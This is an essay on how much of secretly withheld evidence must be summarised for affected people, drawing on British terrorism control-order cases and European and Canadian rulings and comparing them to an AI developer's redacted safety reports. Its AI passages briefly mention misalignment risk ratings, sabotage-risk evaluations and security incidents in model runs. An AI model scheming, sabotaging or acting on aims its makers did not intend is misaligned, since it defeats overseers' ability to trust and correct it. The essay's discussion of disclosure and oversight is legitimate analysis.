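# How Much of Withheld Evidence Must Be Summarised for People Who Cannot See It

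## Evidence that decides a matter but cannot be shown

Courts, government agencies and companies sometimes base decisions on evidence that the people affected are not allowed to see. The evidence might be an informer's account of a terrorist suspect, or an AI developer's record of what its model did in a safety test. Judges have argued for years, above all in British terrorism cases after 2001, over how much of this evidence must be summarised for the people who cannot see it. AI developers, who now publish safety findings with parts missing, have begun to face a similar question.

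The House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. MB* (2007) concerned a control order that the British Home Secretary made on 5 September 2005 against a man the courts call MB. Such an order restricted a person's liberty on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. MB could contest the order, but the judge who heard his challenge found that the whole case against him lay in material MB could not see. In the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Bingham concluded that MB had faced a "bare, unsubstantiated assertion which he could do no more than deny". The later *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), also in the House of Lords, recounts the case and adds that 38 people had by then been subject to control orders.

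On 14 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a risk report, which sets out its evidence and reasoning about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, models acting on aims their makers did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. It repeated the rating in the safety document for two of its models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic redacted one incident, removing it entirely from the public version of the risk report.

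The redaction came to light when Anthropic gave another of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft omitted or over-redacted anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Mythos 5 ranked the missing incident among the most informative about alignment and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. The review is weak evidence on its own, since the reviewer was Anthropic's own product (a conflict it declared at the outset) and spent only 24 minutes on it, but Anthropic called the criticisms fair. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the incident should raise or lower their confidence in the word "low".

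### Reasons for secrecy

The plainest reason for withholding evidence is to protect informers. The UK Supreme Court's judgment on an *application by the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland for Judicial Review* (2025) arose from the inquest into the death of Liam Paul Thompson, whom gunmen shot in Belfast in 1994. It quotes an earlier judge on why the British government will neither confirm nor deny that anyone is an informer. Terrorists may kill a person whom ministers confirm as an informer, while a denial may shift suspicion to somebody else. Once ministers have denied it for one person, a refusal to comment on the next looks like an admission. Silence therefore protects informers only if the government keeps it in nearly every case, including the many where the true answer would be harmless. Informers might also stop talking if they saw the government grow careless.

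For similar reasons, governments protect their methods and the information their allies share in confidence. Potter (2014), in *Freedom of Information and Closed Proceedings*, describes a case in which the British Foreign Office said that disclosures in earlier litigation had already reduced the flow of intelligence to the UK.

Companies also have more ordinary secrets, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows redactions to protect its training methods and the organisations it works with. Sometimes both sides may have information they cannot share. When Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, the agency had to keep certain information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so they tested the filter on hundreds of artificial prompts that Anthropic generated from examples the agency supplied.

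A claim of secrecy may still be unsound. The rules of court for control orders covered national security, international relations, crime and any other circumstances in which disclosure was likely to harm the public interest, and that last category is broad. Baroness Hale, one of the judges in MB's appeal, remarked that authorities elsewhere, when pushed, had found they could disclose more than they first thought.

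### Leaving evidence out, or relying on it in secret

A court that accepts the need for secrecy can still do two very different things with the evidence.

A court can leave the evidence out under a rule called public interest immunity. A minister typically certifies that disclosure would do harm, and the court weighs that harm against the needs of justice and makes the final decision. If it upholds the claim to immunity, neither side can rely on the material. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, the eventual judgment then takes no account of the material, however central it was. As a middle course, the court may order a gist, which is a summary of the withheld evidence written so that the excluded person can see it. In the Thompson inquest, the coroner upheld the minister's claim to immunity over the documents but decided to release two gists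 of their contents, and the government went to court to stop her.

A court can also use a closed material procedure, in which it decides partly on evidence that one party and that party's lawyers cannot see. Open material is the evidence the excluded party may see. Closed material is the evidence that only the judge, the government side and a special advocate may see. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who acts in the excluded party's interests without being that party's lawyer. In the UK Supreme Court's *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), where former detainees were suing the security services, Lord Dyson listed what the excluded party misses: the witnesses, the documents, the argument and the closed part of the judgment. He thought the procedure was in many ways the very opposite of public interest immunity. The court refused to introduce it into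 ordinary damages claims, but Parliament did so two years later.

A summary matters most in a closed procedure, where evidence that a person has never heard of can decide the case against them, and a gist may be all they have to answer. Immunity is also unfair, because the side that holds the document still knows what is in it, and the other side may lose something that would have helped. But under immunity the document cannot count against anyone in the judgment, and a gist restores a little of the excluded information to the case.

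A redacted risk report is closer to the closed procedure than to immunity. Anthropic reached its rating with the missing incident in the draft, then gave the public the rating without the incident. A court would have to reach its decision without immune evidence. But a government in a closed hearing relies on secret evidence that supports its case, whereas a developer may be withholding evidence against its own conclusion.

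### Five levels of disclosure

Disclosure has five levels, from least to most: nothing, the conclusion alone, the allegation or claim, the substance of the evidence, and the full evidence.

AF, another man under a control order, was told almost nothing about the case against him. In 2008 his lawyers told the Administrative Court, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF*, that he had learned none of the significant allegations or evidence. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026, lists "[Appendix redacted]" on its contents page, so readers learn only that there was an appendix.

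A person given only a bare conclusion at least knows the verdict, but can do little more than deny or doubt it. MB was in that position, and so is someone who reads only that a model's risk is low. A longer summary does not necessarily allow a fuller answer. A third man, AE, received fairly lengthy allegations, including that he had a "considerable jihadi pedigree" and had taken part in terrorist training before he came to Britain. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading opinion in the 2009 case, considered nearly all of them too general to answer with anything but a general denial.

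An allegation in the proper sense is specific enough that someone could disprove it. The European Court of Human Rights gave the example of a charge that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can produce an alibi without learning who reported him. In AI, the August 2026 risk report contains a disclosure that is about as precise, on a different subject. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons questions did not run on the platforms where outside workers rate its models, and roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there. A reader can compare that with the company's February report, which had not treated those platforms as a risk. Anthropic has since corrected its February rating.

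Disclosing the substance of the evidence goes further, because it explains what the evidence consists of and how it supports the allegation, while leaving out the dangerous details. Lord Bingham mentioned summaries, redacted documents and anonymised statements as ways of doing this. Potter describes a commercial case in which a Mr Browning wanted the names of companies that had applied for licences to export to Iran. The government department concerned had asked applicants for their views and held 92 replies. Mr Browning received four or five of them, retyped without names or other revealing details, and the appeal tribunal was puzzled that he had not asked for the rest in the same form. Anthropic's account of the missing filters also gives the substance of its evidence. A model searched everything the workers had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the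 company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random selection of 30 test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Nobody outside the company has seen the conversations, but the account gives outsiders enough detail to ask how many bad ones the search missed.

Full evidence means the documents themselves and witnesses whom the other side can name and cross-examine. Anthropic came close to providing this when it gave METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. The public received a redacted version.

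A gist can summarise only the allegation or the substance of the evidence. People who agree that someone is owed "the gist" may therefore still disagree about how much to disclose.

### What a summary is for

The most obvious purpose of disclosure is to catch mistakes. The open case against AF was that he had links with Islamist extremists, some of them affiliated to a banned organisation. Once AF knew their names, he showed that the links were innocent, and both sides came to accept that the open material gave no reasonable grounds for suspicion. He could not answer the closed material in the same way, although the order really rested on it. Lord Justice Sedley, who dissented when AF's case was in the Court of Appeal, warned that it is "seductively easy" to find a case unanswerable after hearing only one side.

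Secrecy can hide flawed arguments as well as factual errors. Potter acted for a group of British parliamentarians who sought Foreign Office papers on rendition, the covert transfer of detainees between countries. The Foreign Office mainly argued that releasing even diplomatic papers could make the United States share less secret intelligence. Potter points out that this step from diplomatic papers to intelligence was new and needed its own evidence. Yet nobody properly told the group about the argument until it had sat through six days of hearings and most of a four-day appeal. The appeal tribunal found the proceedings unfair.

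If Lord Phillips is right, a summary would change the result less often than its defenders suppose. A control order required only reasonable suspicion, and he thought there were bound to be cases in which the closed evidence was so strong that nothing the person said could dispel the suspicion. But he also recognised that, with so low a threshold, suspicion can rest on facts that someone has misread and that the suspect could explain. He did not think it satisfactory to rely on a judge to tell the two kinds of case apart. The argument for a summary as a check on error therefore holds even if errors are rare, as long as the judge cannot reliably identify the cases where they have occurred.

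Giving a summary also shows respect for the person whose interests are at stake. English lawyers have long illustrated this with the story of God hearing Adam's defence before passing sentence. As Lord Hoffmann explained in the 2009 case, God already knew the facts, so he cannot have held the hearing to make the verdict more accurate. People who lose without any chance to influence the result tend to resent it, and Lord Phillips observed that their families and friends will too.

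Finally, even a sparse summary helps others check the decision-maker, because it gives them details to ask about that a bare assurance of safety does not. Anthropic had disclosed that it reviewed 141,006 runs of its models and identified three security incidents. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, legislators asked what period, which models and what kinds of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

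### A person accused and a public exposed

These purposes apply differently to the readers of a risk report than they did in MB. An accused person often knows something that nobody else in the case knows, such as where he was on a given day or why he met a certain man, and a specific allegation lets him use that knowledge in reply. Members of the public have no comparable knowledge of an AI model. If the developer's tests were badly designed, probably only a specialist would notice, and the specialist needs to know about the method more than about the charge. A summary for the public therefore serves mainly to let others check the decision-maker.

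The accused also faces a restriction aimed at him personally and has a legal right to a fair hearing before a court. The public bears a risk spread over many people, has no hearing, and depends on disclosure rules and what developers choose to publish. A court can sometimes give a document to a single suspect, but anything a developer tells the public also reaches its competitors and anyone who wants to misuse the model.

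Some people fall between the accused and the general public. Thompson's family was not accused of anything, but they had far more at stake than the general public, and they had knowledge to contribute. They and their neighbours say that on the day of the killing, local people warned the authorities about a hole in the barrier between the two communities that the gunmen came through.

### Four views

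Some hold that the affected person must always learn enough of the allegations to answer them, however strong the reasons for secrecy. Others hold that how much the person must be told depends on the stakes and other circumstances, and can sometimes be very little. In MB's case, Lord Hoffmann thought that a person who receives no summary is still sufficiently protected if an independent judge sees all the evidence and a special advocate tests it. The strictest view is that nobody should decide a case on evidence the affected person cannot see.

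## The view that a fixed minimum is always owed

Supporters of a fixed minimum accept that courts must sometimes rely on secret evidence, but they hold that the affected person must always be told enough to answer the case. On this view, a government that cannot safely disclose that much has to proceed without the evidence, and may not get the order it wanted.

The best argument for this view is that a rule fixed in advance does not require judges to estimate what the excluded person would have said in reply. If judges could disclose less whenever the secret mattered more, they would need that estimate to decide how little was fair. But the person cannot reply to evidence he does not know about, and everything before the judge comes from the other side, so the estimate is least reliable when the person knows least.

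In British control order cases, judges hardly weighed fairness to the suspect against the case for secrecy. In AF's 2009 appeal to the House of Lords, Baroness Hale set out the principles that, according to the special advocates, courts applied when the government objected to disclosure. Courts did not consider the interests of justice in routine decisions, and it made no difference that a document might help the suspect. They assumed that anything he learned would reach the whole world. They also treated disclosure as harmful if it merely strengthened a suspicion he already had about the source, so his belief that his phone was tapped was no reason to confirm it. The special advocates reported that the vast majority of the government's objections succeeded. Under such rules, only a fixed minimum makes courts take account of fairness to the suspect.

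### General assertions and specific allegations

The minimum took its present form in the European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). After the September 2001 attacks, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals whom he suspected of international terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture at home. Eleven detainees, four of whom had been held for more than three years, complained to the court. They could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a British tribunal that saw all the evidence, but they and their lawyers saw only the open part.

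The Strasbourg court agreed that al-Qaeda had created a public emergency and that the state had a strong interest in protecting its sources, and it found no sign that the government had withheld more than it needed to. The government also argued that an absolute right to disclosure would override other people's right to life. The court still held that each detainee must have a real chance to challenge the allegations against him. Because the detention was so long and appeared to have no end, the court required substantially the same fairness as in a criminal trial.

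Whether a man had that chance depended on the open material. He had it if the open material contained most of the evidence and was the main basis for the decision. If nearly all the evidence was secret, the hearing could still be fair, provided that the allegations were as specific as the training-camp charge several of the men faced, which gave a place and dates. But if the open material contained only general assertions, and the tribunal relied solely or to a decisive degree on closed evidence, the hearing was unfair.

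Two of the eleven had left Britain before the hearings, so the court applied this test to the other nine and found that five had learned enough. The allegations against those five covered purchases of specific telecommunications equipment, possession of documents linked to named suspects, and meetings with named suspects on stated dates and at stated places. Two others had learned little more than that they allegedly belonged to named extremist groups linked to al-Qaeda, and the court held that they could not effectively challenge this allegation.

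The last two men were accused of raising money for terrorist groups. One had seen open evidence that large sums had moved through his bank account, and the other had seen open evidence that he had raised money by fraud. Neither had seen anything that connected the money with terrorism, which was the claim they needed to answer, and the court found in their favour. A person can therefore know a good deal about the case against him and still have less than the minimum, if he has not seen the part that makes his conduct suspicious.

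The strength of the secret evidence made no difference. The British tribunal had judged that the closed material it relied on against one of the two men accused of belonging to an extremist group could have no innocent explanation. It had "no doubt" that the other had engaged in certain terrorist activities. The Strasbourg court held, without looking at the closed material, that both men had had unfair hearings.

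### The test of effective instructions

British judges had already been arguing for several years about whether there was a minimum. When MB and AF first came before the House of Lords in 2007, Lord Bingham thought fairness included a minimum of protection that could never be reduced, while Lord Hoffmann thought a special advocate was always enough protection. The other three judges expected that a suspect could usually have a fair hearing with a special advocate's help, and left trial judges to identify the rare cases in which he could not.

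The trial judges then disagreed about what this ruling meant. Mr Justice Mitting concluded that AN, a British citizen whose open case included general allegations of planning attacks, had to learn the gist of the grounds for suspecting him. Mr Justice Silber decided that no minimum existed and upheld the order against AE, although he accepted that the open case went "nowhere near" setting out the full case against him. In October 2008 a majority of the Court of Appeal sided with Silber. They added that if there was a minimum at all, the government could sometimes meet it with as little as AF had received, which was "very little indeed". AF's first control order had confined him to his flat for 18 hours a day.

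Nine judges of the House of Lords began hearing the three men's appeals less than two weeks after the Strasbourg ruling, and all nine found for the men. Lord Phillips's test was that a person under a control order must have enough information about the allegations "to enable him to give effective instructions in relation to those allegations". Instructions are what a client tells his lawyer about his side of the story and where to find the witnesses or papers that support it. The judge must therefore ask whether the man, after reading the open material, could tell the special advocate anything useful he knows.

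The judges were unanimous in the result but disagreed about whether the rule was right. Lord Hope thought that a principled court could hardly have decided otherwise, and Lord Scott believed that English common law would have led to the same result without the Strasbourg ruling. But Lord Hoffmann considered that ruling wrong and followed it "with very considerable regret", because Britain had bound itself by treaty to accept such rulings. Lord Carswell remarked that not everyone would think it the better approach. The vote settled British law, but it is weaker evidence that the rule is a good one.

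Under the minimum, the suspect must be told the allegation, but most of the evidence can stay secret, including its details and sources. Lord Brown said the suspect must receive the substance of the essential allegation, and called the European rule something of a compromise. In a criminal trial, a conviction may not rest solely or decisively on the statements of a witness whose identity the defendant does not know, but a man under a control order need not be told who accused him or even what the accuser said. Lord Hope warned, however, that an effective challenge was a fairly high standard, and he thought the suspect needs details when the case against him depends on them.

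A fixed minimum does not force a government to reveal a secret. The legislation told judges to let the Home Secretary withhold anything whose disclosure would harm the public interest. In 2007 Baroness Hale read into it an exception for cases where withholding would make the hearing unfair. Under her approach, the Home Secretary can then either disclose more or keep the material secret and stop relying on it. If the order cannot stand without the material, the court quashes it. Lord Brown expected ministers to weigh the harm from disclosure against the harm from losing the order before deciding.

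The suspect gains a right not to live under the order unless he learns the case for it. A government that finds this too burdensome can also try to change the law. Baroness Hale pointed out that it could consider formally suspending the right to a fair hearing, and Lord Scott noted that Parliament could expressly allow control orders without a fair hearing. He complained that ministers had been unwilling to admit publicly that they might be curtailing that right, and to face the political consequences.

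### One allegation at three levels of detail

The table below uses the training-camp allegation to show what the minimum gives a person and what it leaves out. The general version is close to what AE received. The place, dates and evidence in the other two versions are invented.

| Level | What the man learns | How he can answer |
|---|---|---|
| General assertion | Before he came to Britain, he took part in terrorist training. | He can deny it. He can also describe his life before he arrived, and hope that he covers the right months. |
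| Specific allegation | Between 4 and 25 June 2001, he attended a training camp outside the town of K. | He can produce payslips, hospital records or witnesses that place him elsewhere. He can admit that he was near K. and explain that he went to a wedding. He can show that the camp had closed by then. |
| Substance of the evidence | Someone who was at the camp recognised him in a photograph. A person using his passport crossed the border on 2 June. | He can give any of the answers above. He can also say that the photograph shows his brother, or that a thief took his passport in May and he reported it to the police. |

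Disclosing the place and the dates helps the man most, because he can then offer evidence that neither the judge nor the special advocate could have found without him. A guilty man could use the dates to invent an alibi, but the government can check it, and a false alibi would count against him. Disclosing the dates may not endanger the source if enough people knew who was at the camp that month. But Lord Brown accepted that an allegation sometimes cannot be separated from the evidence for it, or the evidence from its source. National security may then have to give way.

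The fixed minimum normally covers only the specific allegation, and some innocent people need to know more. Suppose the man spent June 2001 at home, out of work, and eight years later nobody remembers seeing him. Knowing the dates lets him do little more than deny the allegation. The theft of his passport would clear him, but he has no reason to mention it because he does not know the case against him rests on a passport. The special advocate can see the border record and suggest that somebody else used the passport, but cannot know it was stolen.

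The minimum therefore works best for innocent people who can offer an alibi or explain their own conduct. It does less for someone whom the authorities have confused with another person. The Strasbourg decision on the two alleged fund-raisers suggests that judges may sometimes have to require disclosure of more than a date and a place, since those men were not told how their money was allegedly linked to terrorism. Lord Phillips also allowed for this, saying that the trial judge must consider whether fairness required further disclosure.

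### What happened to the control orders

Lord Hoffmann feared that the Strasbourg ruling might destroy the whole system of control orders. *Counter–Terrorism Policy and Human Rights (Sixteenth Report)* (2010), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes what the government did afterwards, which gives some idea of whether he was right. The Home Secretary reviewed every order then in force and reported in September 2009 that some already met the new test. He revoked AF's order because he decided he could not make the disclosure the court required. In another case he made the disclosure and kept the order.

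Ministers also tried to avoid the choice. After the court directed that AN's order be revoked, the Home Office immediately served him with a less restrictive one and told him nothing more about the case. In other cases the Home Secretary replaced strict orders with "light touch" ones and argued that the right to a fair hearing did not apply to them. The High Court rejected that argument in November 2009. The committee called the government's approach to the ruling "minimalist" and wanted the government to review the evidence behind each order more thoroughly.

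Between September and December 2009, six control orders ended, three of them because the government could not meet the disclosure test. In two of those three cases, it imposed a light-touch order instead. Twelve orders remained in force in mid-December.

In *AN v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2010), the Court of Appeal considered whether the abandoned orders had ever been valid. AN was facing prosecution for breaching his order, and AE and AF wanted damages for about three and a half years under restriction. The Home Secretary argued that he had acted reasonably on the law as the courts then understood it. Lord Justice Maurice Kay thought this argument was fundamentally flawed, because to prove that he had had good grounds from the beginning, the Home Secretary would need to rely on the evidence he refused to disclose. The court quashed the orders from the day he had made them,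 so refusing to disclose evidence may invalidate an order retrospectively as well as end it.

By the time Parliament replaced control orders with a milder system at the end of 2011, 52 men had been subject to them. Ministers had revoked three men's orders because they judged that the disclosure required after AF's case would do too much damage. Control orders remained in use for two and a half years after the ruling, and in that time judges upheld several after checking that the men knew enough of the case against them.

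These figures probably understate how much the ruling hampered ministers, since nobody can count the orders they never sought because they knew they would have to disclose too much. But Lord Carlile, who reviewed the legislation for the government and read the secret intelligence in every case, also thought the ruling had left control orders workable. According to the Joint Committee, he concluded that in most cases the government should be able to disclose enough without harming the public interest.

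### Would disclosure make any difference?

A fixed minimum applies even when the secret evidence looks so strong that no reply could help, though several judges thought this pointless. In the 2007 case, Lord Brown suggested that a hearing could still be fair if the judge was quite sure that no challenge could have succeeded. When AF's case went back to the trial court, Mr Justice Stanley Burnton found that the special advocates' efforts had been ineffective because they had no instructions from AF. But he was also sure that no challenge to one aspect of the evidence could have succeeded. AF's order would have survived if the law had recognised Lord Brown's exception, but the judge held that it did not.

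Lord Hoffmann made the fullest case for an exception in 2009. He argued that disclosure is usually harmless, but when it would damage the public interest, a court has to ask whether withholding the evidence would really be unfair in that case. He admitted that evidence that seems irrefutable is occasionally refuted, but said most lawyers know this is rare. He added that any procedure carries some risk of error. People say that ten guilty men, or even a hundred, should go free before one innocent man suffers, but he wrote that "the figures matter" because a system that freed a thousand might not adequately protect the public. Despite his conclusion, Lord Phillips agreed with part of this. He believed that with able judges and dedicated special advocates, courts could have used the exception without a significant risk of unjust results.

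Lord Justice Sedley had based his warning about one-sided cases on experience. He described an advocate who is delighted with a respectable witness's evidence until ten minutes of well-informed cross-examination wreck it. He said "you can never know" what difference disclosure might have made. Lord Hope saw much force in this. He also endorsed Sedley's view that a judge who finds a hearing fair when the affected person had no chance to answer is abandoning the function that the system needs a judge to perform.

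A further weakness in Lord Hoffmann's point about rarity is that lawyers learn how often strong evidence collapses by seeing the other side attack it in open cases. In a closed case, the one person who could spot a mistake never sees the evidence, so the mistake is likely to stay hidden. Experience of open trials cannot show how many mistakes go unnoticed in closed ones.

One mistake did come to light, in a slightly different setting. A judge hearing the cases of two men under control orders saw a photograph of a third man, BF, holding a gun, and inferred that BF had been involved in terrorism. BF took no part in that hearing, but he later explained the photograph at his own criminal trial. The government conceded that it came from a family holiday in 2002, not from 2008 as the case against him had assumed, and had nothing to do with terrorism. The error arose from BF's absence rather than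 from secrecy, but it was still a confident conclusion that he could correct as soon as he had the chance. A court nevertheless upheld BF's own control order on the other evidence, which gives some support to Lord Hoffmann's view.

Exceptions meant for rare cases may also become common. In 2007 the three judges who took the middle position expected unfair hearings to be the exception. Within a year, AE had lost his case on allegations that he could only deny, and the Court of Appeal had accepted that a man might be told almost nothing about the case against him. Baroness Hale, one of the three, later wrote that she had been "far too sanguine" about the chances of a fair hearing with special advocates.

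Lord Hoffmann was right to ask for figures, and the best available come from the years after the ruling. In Britain the government lost a small number of orders because of the fixed minimum, and it replaced some of them with lighter ones. That is far fewer than a thousand dangerous men at liberty, although even one could do terrible harm. Without the minimum, judges might have restricted an unknown number of people by mistake, with no means of finding out. On this evidence the fixed minimum looks justified, at least where the state imposes restrictions this severe.

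### Canada and the European Union

Under Canada's early procedure for deporting people on national security grounds, a judge heard all the evidence in private and the person received a statement summarising the case "as far as possible". The European Court of Human Rights praised this procedure in 1996, but the quoted words set no minimum, since a stronger claim to secrecy would allow the summary to reveal less.

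The Supreme Court of Canada struck down a later version of the procedure in *Charkaoui* (2007), holding that a person whose liberty is in jeopardy must know the case they have to meet. English judges disagreed about what the decision required. Lord Hope cited it in support of a minimum. Mr Justice Ouseley, who first heard AF's case, noted that the Canadian court had recommended some form of special advocate without suggesting that any core of the case must always be disclosed.

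Canada's Parliament responded by adding special advocates. It still required the judge to provide a summary that leaves the person "reasonably informed" of the government's case but contains nothing harmful to national security. In some cases no summary can do both. *Harkat* (2014) concerned an Algerian man whom ministers wanted to remove from Canada over alleged terrorist links. The Supreme Court held that the person must always learn enough to give meaningful instructions to his own lawyers and meaningful guidance to the special advocates. If the government cannot safely disclose that much, it must withdraw the evidence, even if its case then fails. This is very close to the British rule. Harkat lost because the court found that he had known enough.

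The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed the question in a case about EU citizens' right to move between member states. ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived in Britain for years when the government refused to let him back in for security reasons. In 2013 the court held that a state may withhold evidence in such a case but must always tell the person the "essence of the grounds". When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal interpreted this as a minimum that national security cannot override.

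The European phrase, "essence of the grounds", is looser than the British test. The British test requires a judge to ask whether the particular person could use the information to reply. The European phrase describes only what the information must contain, and a sentence stating that someone belonged to a terrorist network might satisfy it. The Strasbourg court found that statements of that kind gave too little information.

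Later rulings have strengthened the EU minimum. In 2022 the Court of Justice considered the case of a Syrian who had lost his refugee status in Hungary after the security services objected to him without giving reasons. The court held that denying him even the substance of their objection breached EU law, and that a judge's access to the secret file could not make up for this. In April 2024 it applied the same minimum to foreign relatives of Hungarian citizens. Judges need not have the power to declassify documents, it held, but they must be able to draw the consequences if the authorities refuse to disclose the grounds. The authorities therefore have much the same choice as a British Home Secretary. Three months later the court extended the minimum to a Slovak company that had lost its clearance to handle classified EU documents, a case in which nobody faced detention or removal.

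## The view that what is owed depends on the stakes

The fixed minimum developed in cases about detention and control orders, but courts also hear secret evidence in disputes about jobs, damages, banking and immigration. Supporters of a sliding scale think a court should consider how much the person stands to lose, how much harm disclosure would do, and what else protects the person. On this view, someone who faces years of restriction must have a proper summary, while for someone suing for money a thin summary or none may be enough, provided the rest of the procedure is strong.

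One reason for this view is that the minimum burdens the state more in some cases than in others. A Home Secretary who cannot safely explain a control order can drop it, but a government being sued cannot drop the claim against it. If it is barred from using its secret evidence, it may have to pay a person whose claim is false.

A summary is also only one of several protections against mistakes. A judge can read the whole file, order the government to release anything that is not really sensitive, and draw inferences in the excluded person's favour. A special advocate can cross-examine the witnesses. These offsetting safeguards, which make up for what the person does not learn, work better in some cases than in others. A man accused of attending a training camp may be the only one who can prove he did not. But if the question is why officials refused him a job, most of the evidence is in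 their own files, where a special advocate can look for it.

Supporters of a fixed minimum object that judges cannot know what an excluded person would have said. Under the scale, judges need only decide whether the dispute concerns matters the person is likely to know about, which is easier. They will sometimes get this wrong, but a mistake does less harm when the stakes are lower.

### An immigration officer's security clearance

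The leading British case is the UK Supreme Court's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011). Kashif Tariq was an immigration officer. In August 2006 police arrested his brother and his cousin during an investigation into a suspected plot to attack transatlantic flights. The police released his brother without charge, but his cousin later received a life sentence. The Home Office suspended Tariq nine days after the arrests and withdrew his security clearance in December 2006. It had no information that he was involved in any plot, but said it feared that suspects might press him to find out whether the authorities had flagged them, or to smuggle prohibited items past airport security.

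Tariq claimed that the Home Office had discriminated against him because of his race or religion, for example by assuming that Muslims or people of Pakistani origin were easy to influence. An employment tribunal ordered a closed material procedure for part of the case. Two higher courts held that Tariq, like AF, must then receive enough detail to give effective instructions. The Supreme Court disagreed, with only Lord Kerr dissenting.

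Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment, pointed out that the Strasbourg court had based its strict rule for the detainees on the effect of long detention. Tariq was a free man seeking damages. The court had also accepted much greater secrecy in other cases. It had let Sweden refuse a man a job at a museum next to a naval base because of information he could not see. In 2010 it had let a British tribunal reject a complaint about the interception of communications without saying whether any had taken place.

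Much of the argument was about what would happen if the Home Office could not use its evidence. Tariq's lawyers said it could simply pay him. Lord Brown called this "wholly preposterous", because a government that paid off bad claims would face repeated findings of racial or religious discrimination, which would damage relations between racial groups. Lord Mance noted that a court might instead declare the claim impossible to try, in which case Tariq would lose without a hearing. A closed hearing would at least produce a decision on the merits.

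Lord Brown also imagined that the secret might be that a relative had told investigators in confidence that Tariq saw more of the suspects than he admitted. Any detail about the discrepancy could identify the relative and put them in danger.

Lord Dyson gave the best reason for thinking that Tariq could manage without a gist. The tribunal had to decide only whether discrimination had affected the decision, not whether Tariq was a security risk, and a judge and a special advocate could investigate much of that without his help. This seems right, but if the file contained a relative's lie about Tariq, the tribunal could correctly find that officials had believed it and had not discriminated, and he would never learn of the lie.

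Lord Hope added that Tariq was "a volunteer, not a conscript", since he had chosen a job that required vetting. This argument is weaker because Tariq complained of discrimination, and he had agreed only to let officials check his background in secret.

The court did not rule out giving Tariq a gist. He already knew the general reasons for the decision, and the tribunal had to keep considering whether to give him more, weighing the need for secrecy, the importance of the allegations to the Home Office's defence, and the importance of disclosure to his claim. Lord Dyson relied mainly on the need to protect vetting, and said that the balance might be different in other civil cases. Tariq complained to the European Court of Human Rights, where three judges declared his case inadmissible in *Gulamhussein and Tariq v. the United Kingdom* (2018). Graham (2018) writes in *Tariq v United Kingdom*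 that the decision approved the British courts' approach.

### The European Court's method

The Strasbourg court first asks whether the state needed to limit disclosure, and then whether other safeguards made up for the limit. If they did not, the limit has damaged what the court calls the "very essence" of the right, and the procedure was unfair. The court decides whether the essence has survived by looking at the proceedings as a whole, so the essence is not a fixed amount of information.

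The European Court of Human Rights' *Regner v. the Czech Republic* (2017) concerned a senior official in the Czech defence ministry. In 2006 the National Security Authority revoked his security clearance because of a report from the intelligence service. Czech law prevented the authority from telling him what the report said, although the report had the lowest level of classification. Regner told a court in Prague that he suspected military intelligence of taking revenge on him for refusing to co-operate beyond his legal duties. The Supreme Administrative Court read the report and found specific, detailed information about his conduct and lifestyle, none of it connected with that refusal. Regner therefore learned that his suspicion was wrong, but little else about why he had lost his clearance.

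Regner lost in Strasbourg mainly because of the Czech judges' powers. They could read every secret document, order the disclosure of any that did not deserve secrecy, and overturn the decision on grounds he had never raised. They had also explained that the report had to stay secret because it might reveal the intelligence service's methods and sources or lead to attempts to influence witnesses. In 2011 prosecutors charged Regner and 51 others over the award of defence contracts, and a court later convicted him. The Strasbourg judges found it understandable that the authorities had acted quickly and without revealing their suspicions. They thought a brief account of the accusations would have been desirable, but did not require one.

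Ten of the seventeen judges voted against Regner, but only eight of them accepted that the safeguards had made up for the secrecy. The other two thought the right to a fair hearing did not apply to his case. Five of the dissenters doubted that telling an official he was suspected of corruption would reveal how anyone had found out. If he was guilty, losing his clearance would already have put him on his guard. They also pointed out that Tariq had at least known the general reasons for the decision against him.

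Adeel Muhammad and Ramzan Muhammad, Pakistani students at a university in Sibiu, won their case at the European Court of Human Rights in *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020). On the evening of 4 December 2012, police summoned them to appear in court in Bucharest at nine the next morning, and they travelled there overnight by bus. The prosecutors' application said that they intended to endanger national security, but supported this only with references to legislation. When the students said they did not understand why they were there, the Bucharest court replied that only the judge could read the documents. They asked for a lawyer, and the court refused, saying they should have asked earlier in the hearing. It banned them from Romania for fifteen years the same day.

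The Strasbourg judgment sets out two principles that form a sliding scale. The less a person learns, the stronger the other safeguards must be, and they must also be stronger if the consequences for that person are particularly serious. The court also examines the safeguards more strictly if national judges did not properly consider whether secrecy was necessary.

According to the legal website ECHRCaseLaw, the Strasbourg court found that Romania's judges had neither assessed the need to keep the documents from the students nor given concrete reasons for doing so. The day after the hearing, the intelligence service undermined the case for secrecy by issuing a press release about a suspected plot, linked to al-Qaeda, to attack Romania during the end-of-year holidays. The students hired two lawyers for their appeal, but neither had the clearance to read the file. Courthouse News' *Romania Fined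 for Deporting Students Accused of Terrorism* reports that the Strasbourg court rejected a press release as a way of informing people about the case against them, and awarded each man 10,000 euros.

The results differed more because of procedure than because of how much the men knew. Regner learned no more about the facts than the students did, but he had a lawyer, several years to argue his case, and judges who explained why the report was secret. He also stood to lose a senior post, while the students were losing the right to live and study in the country.

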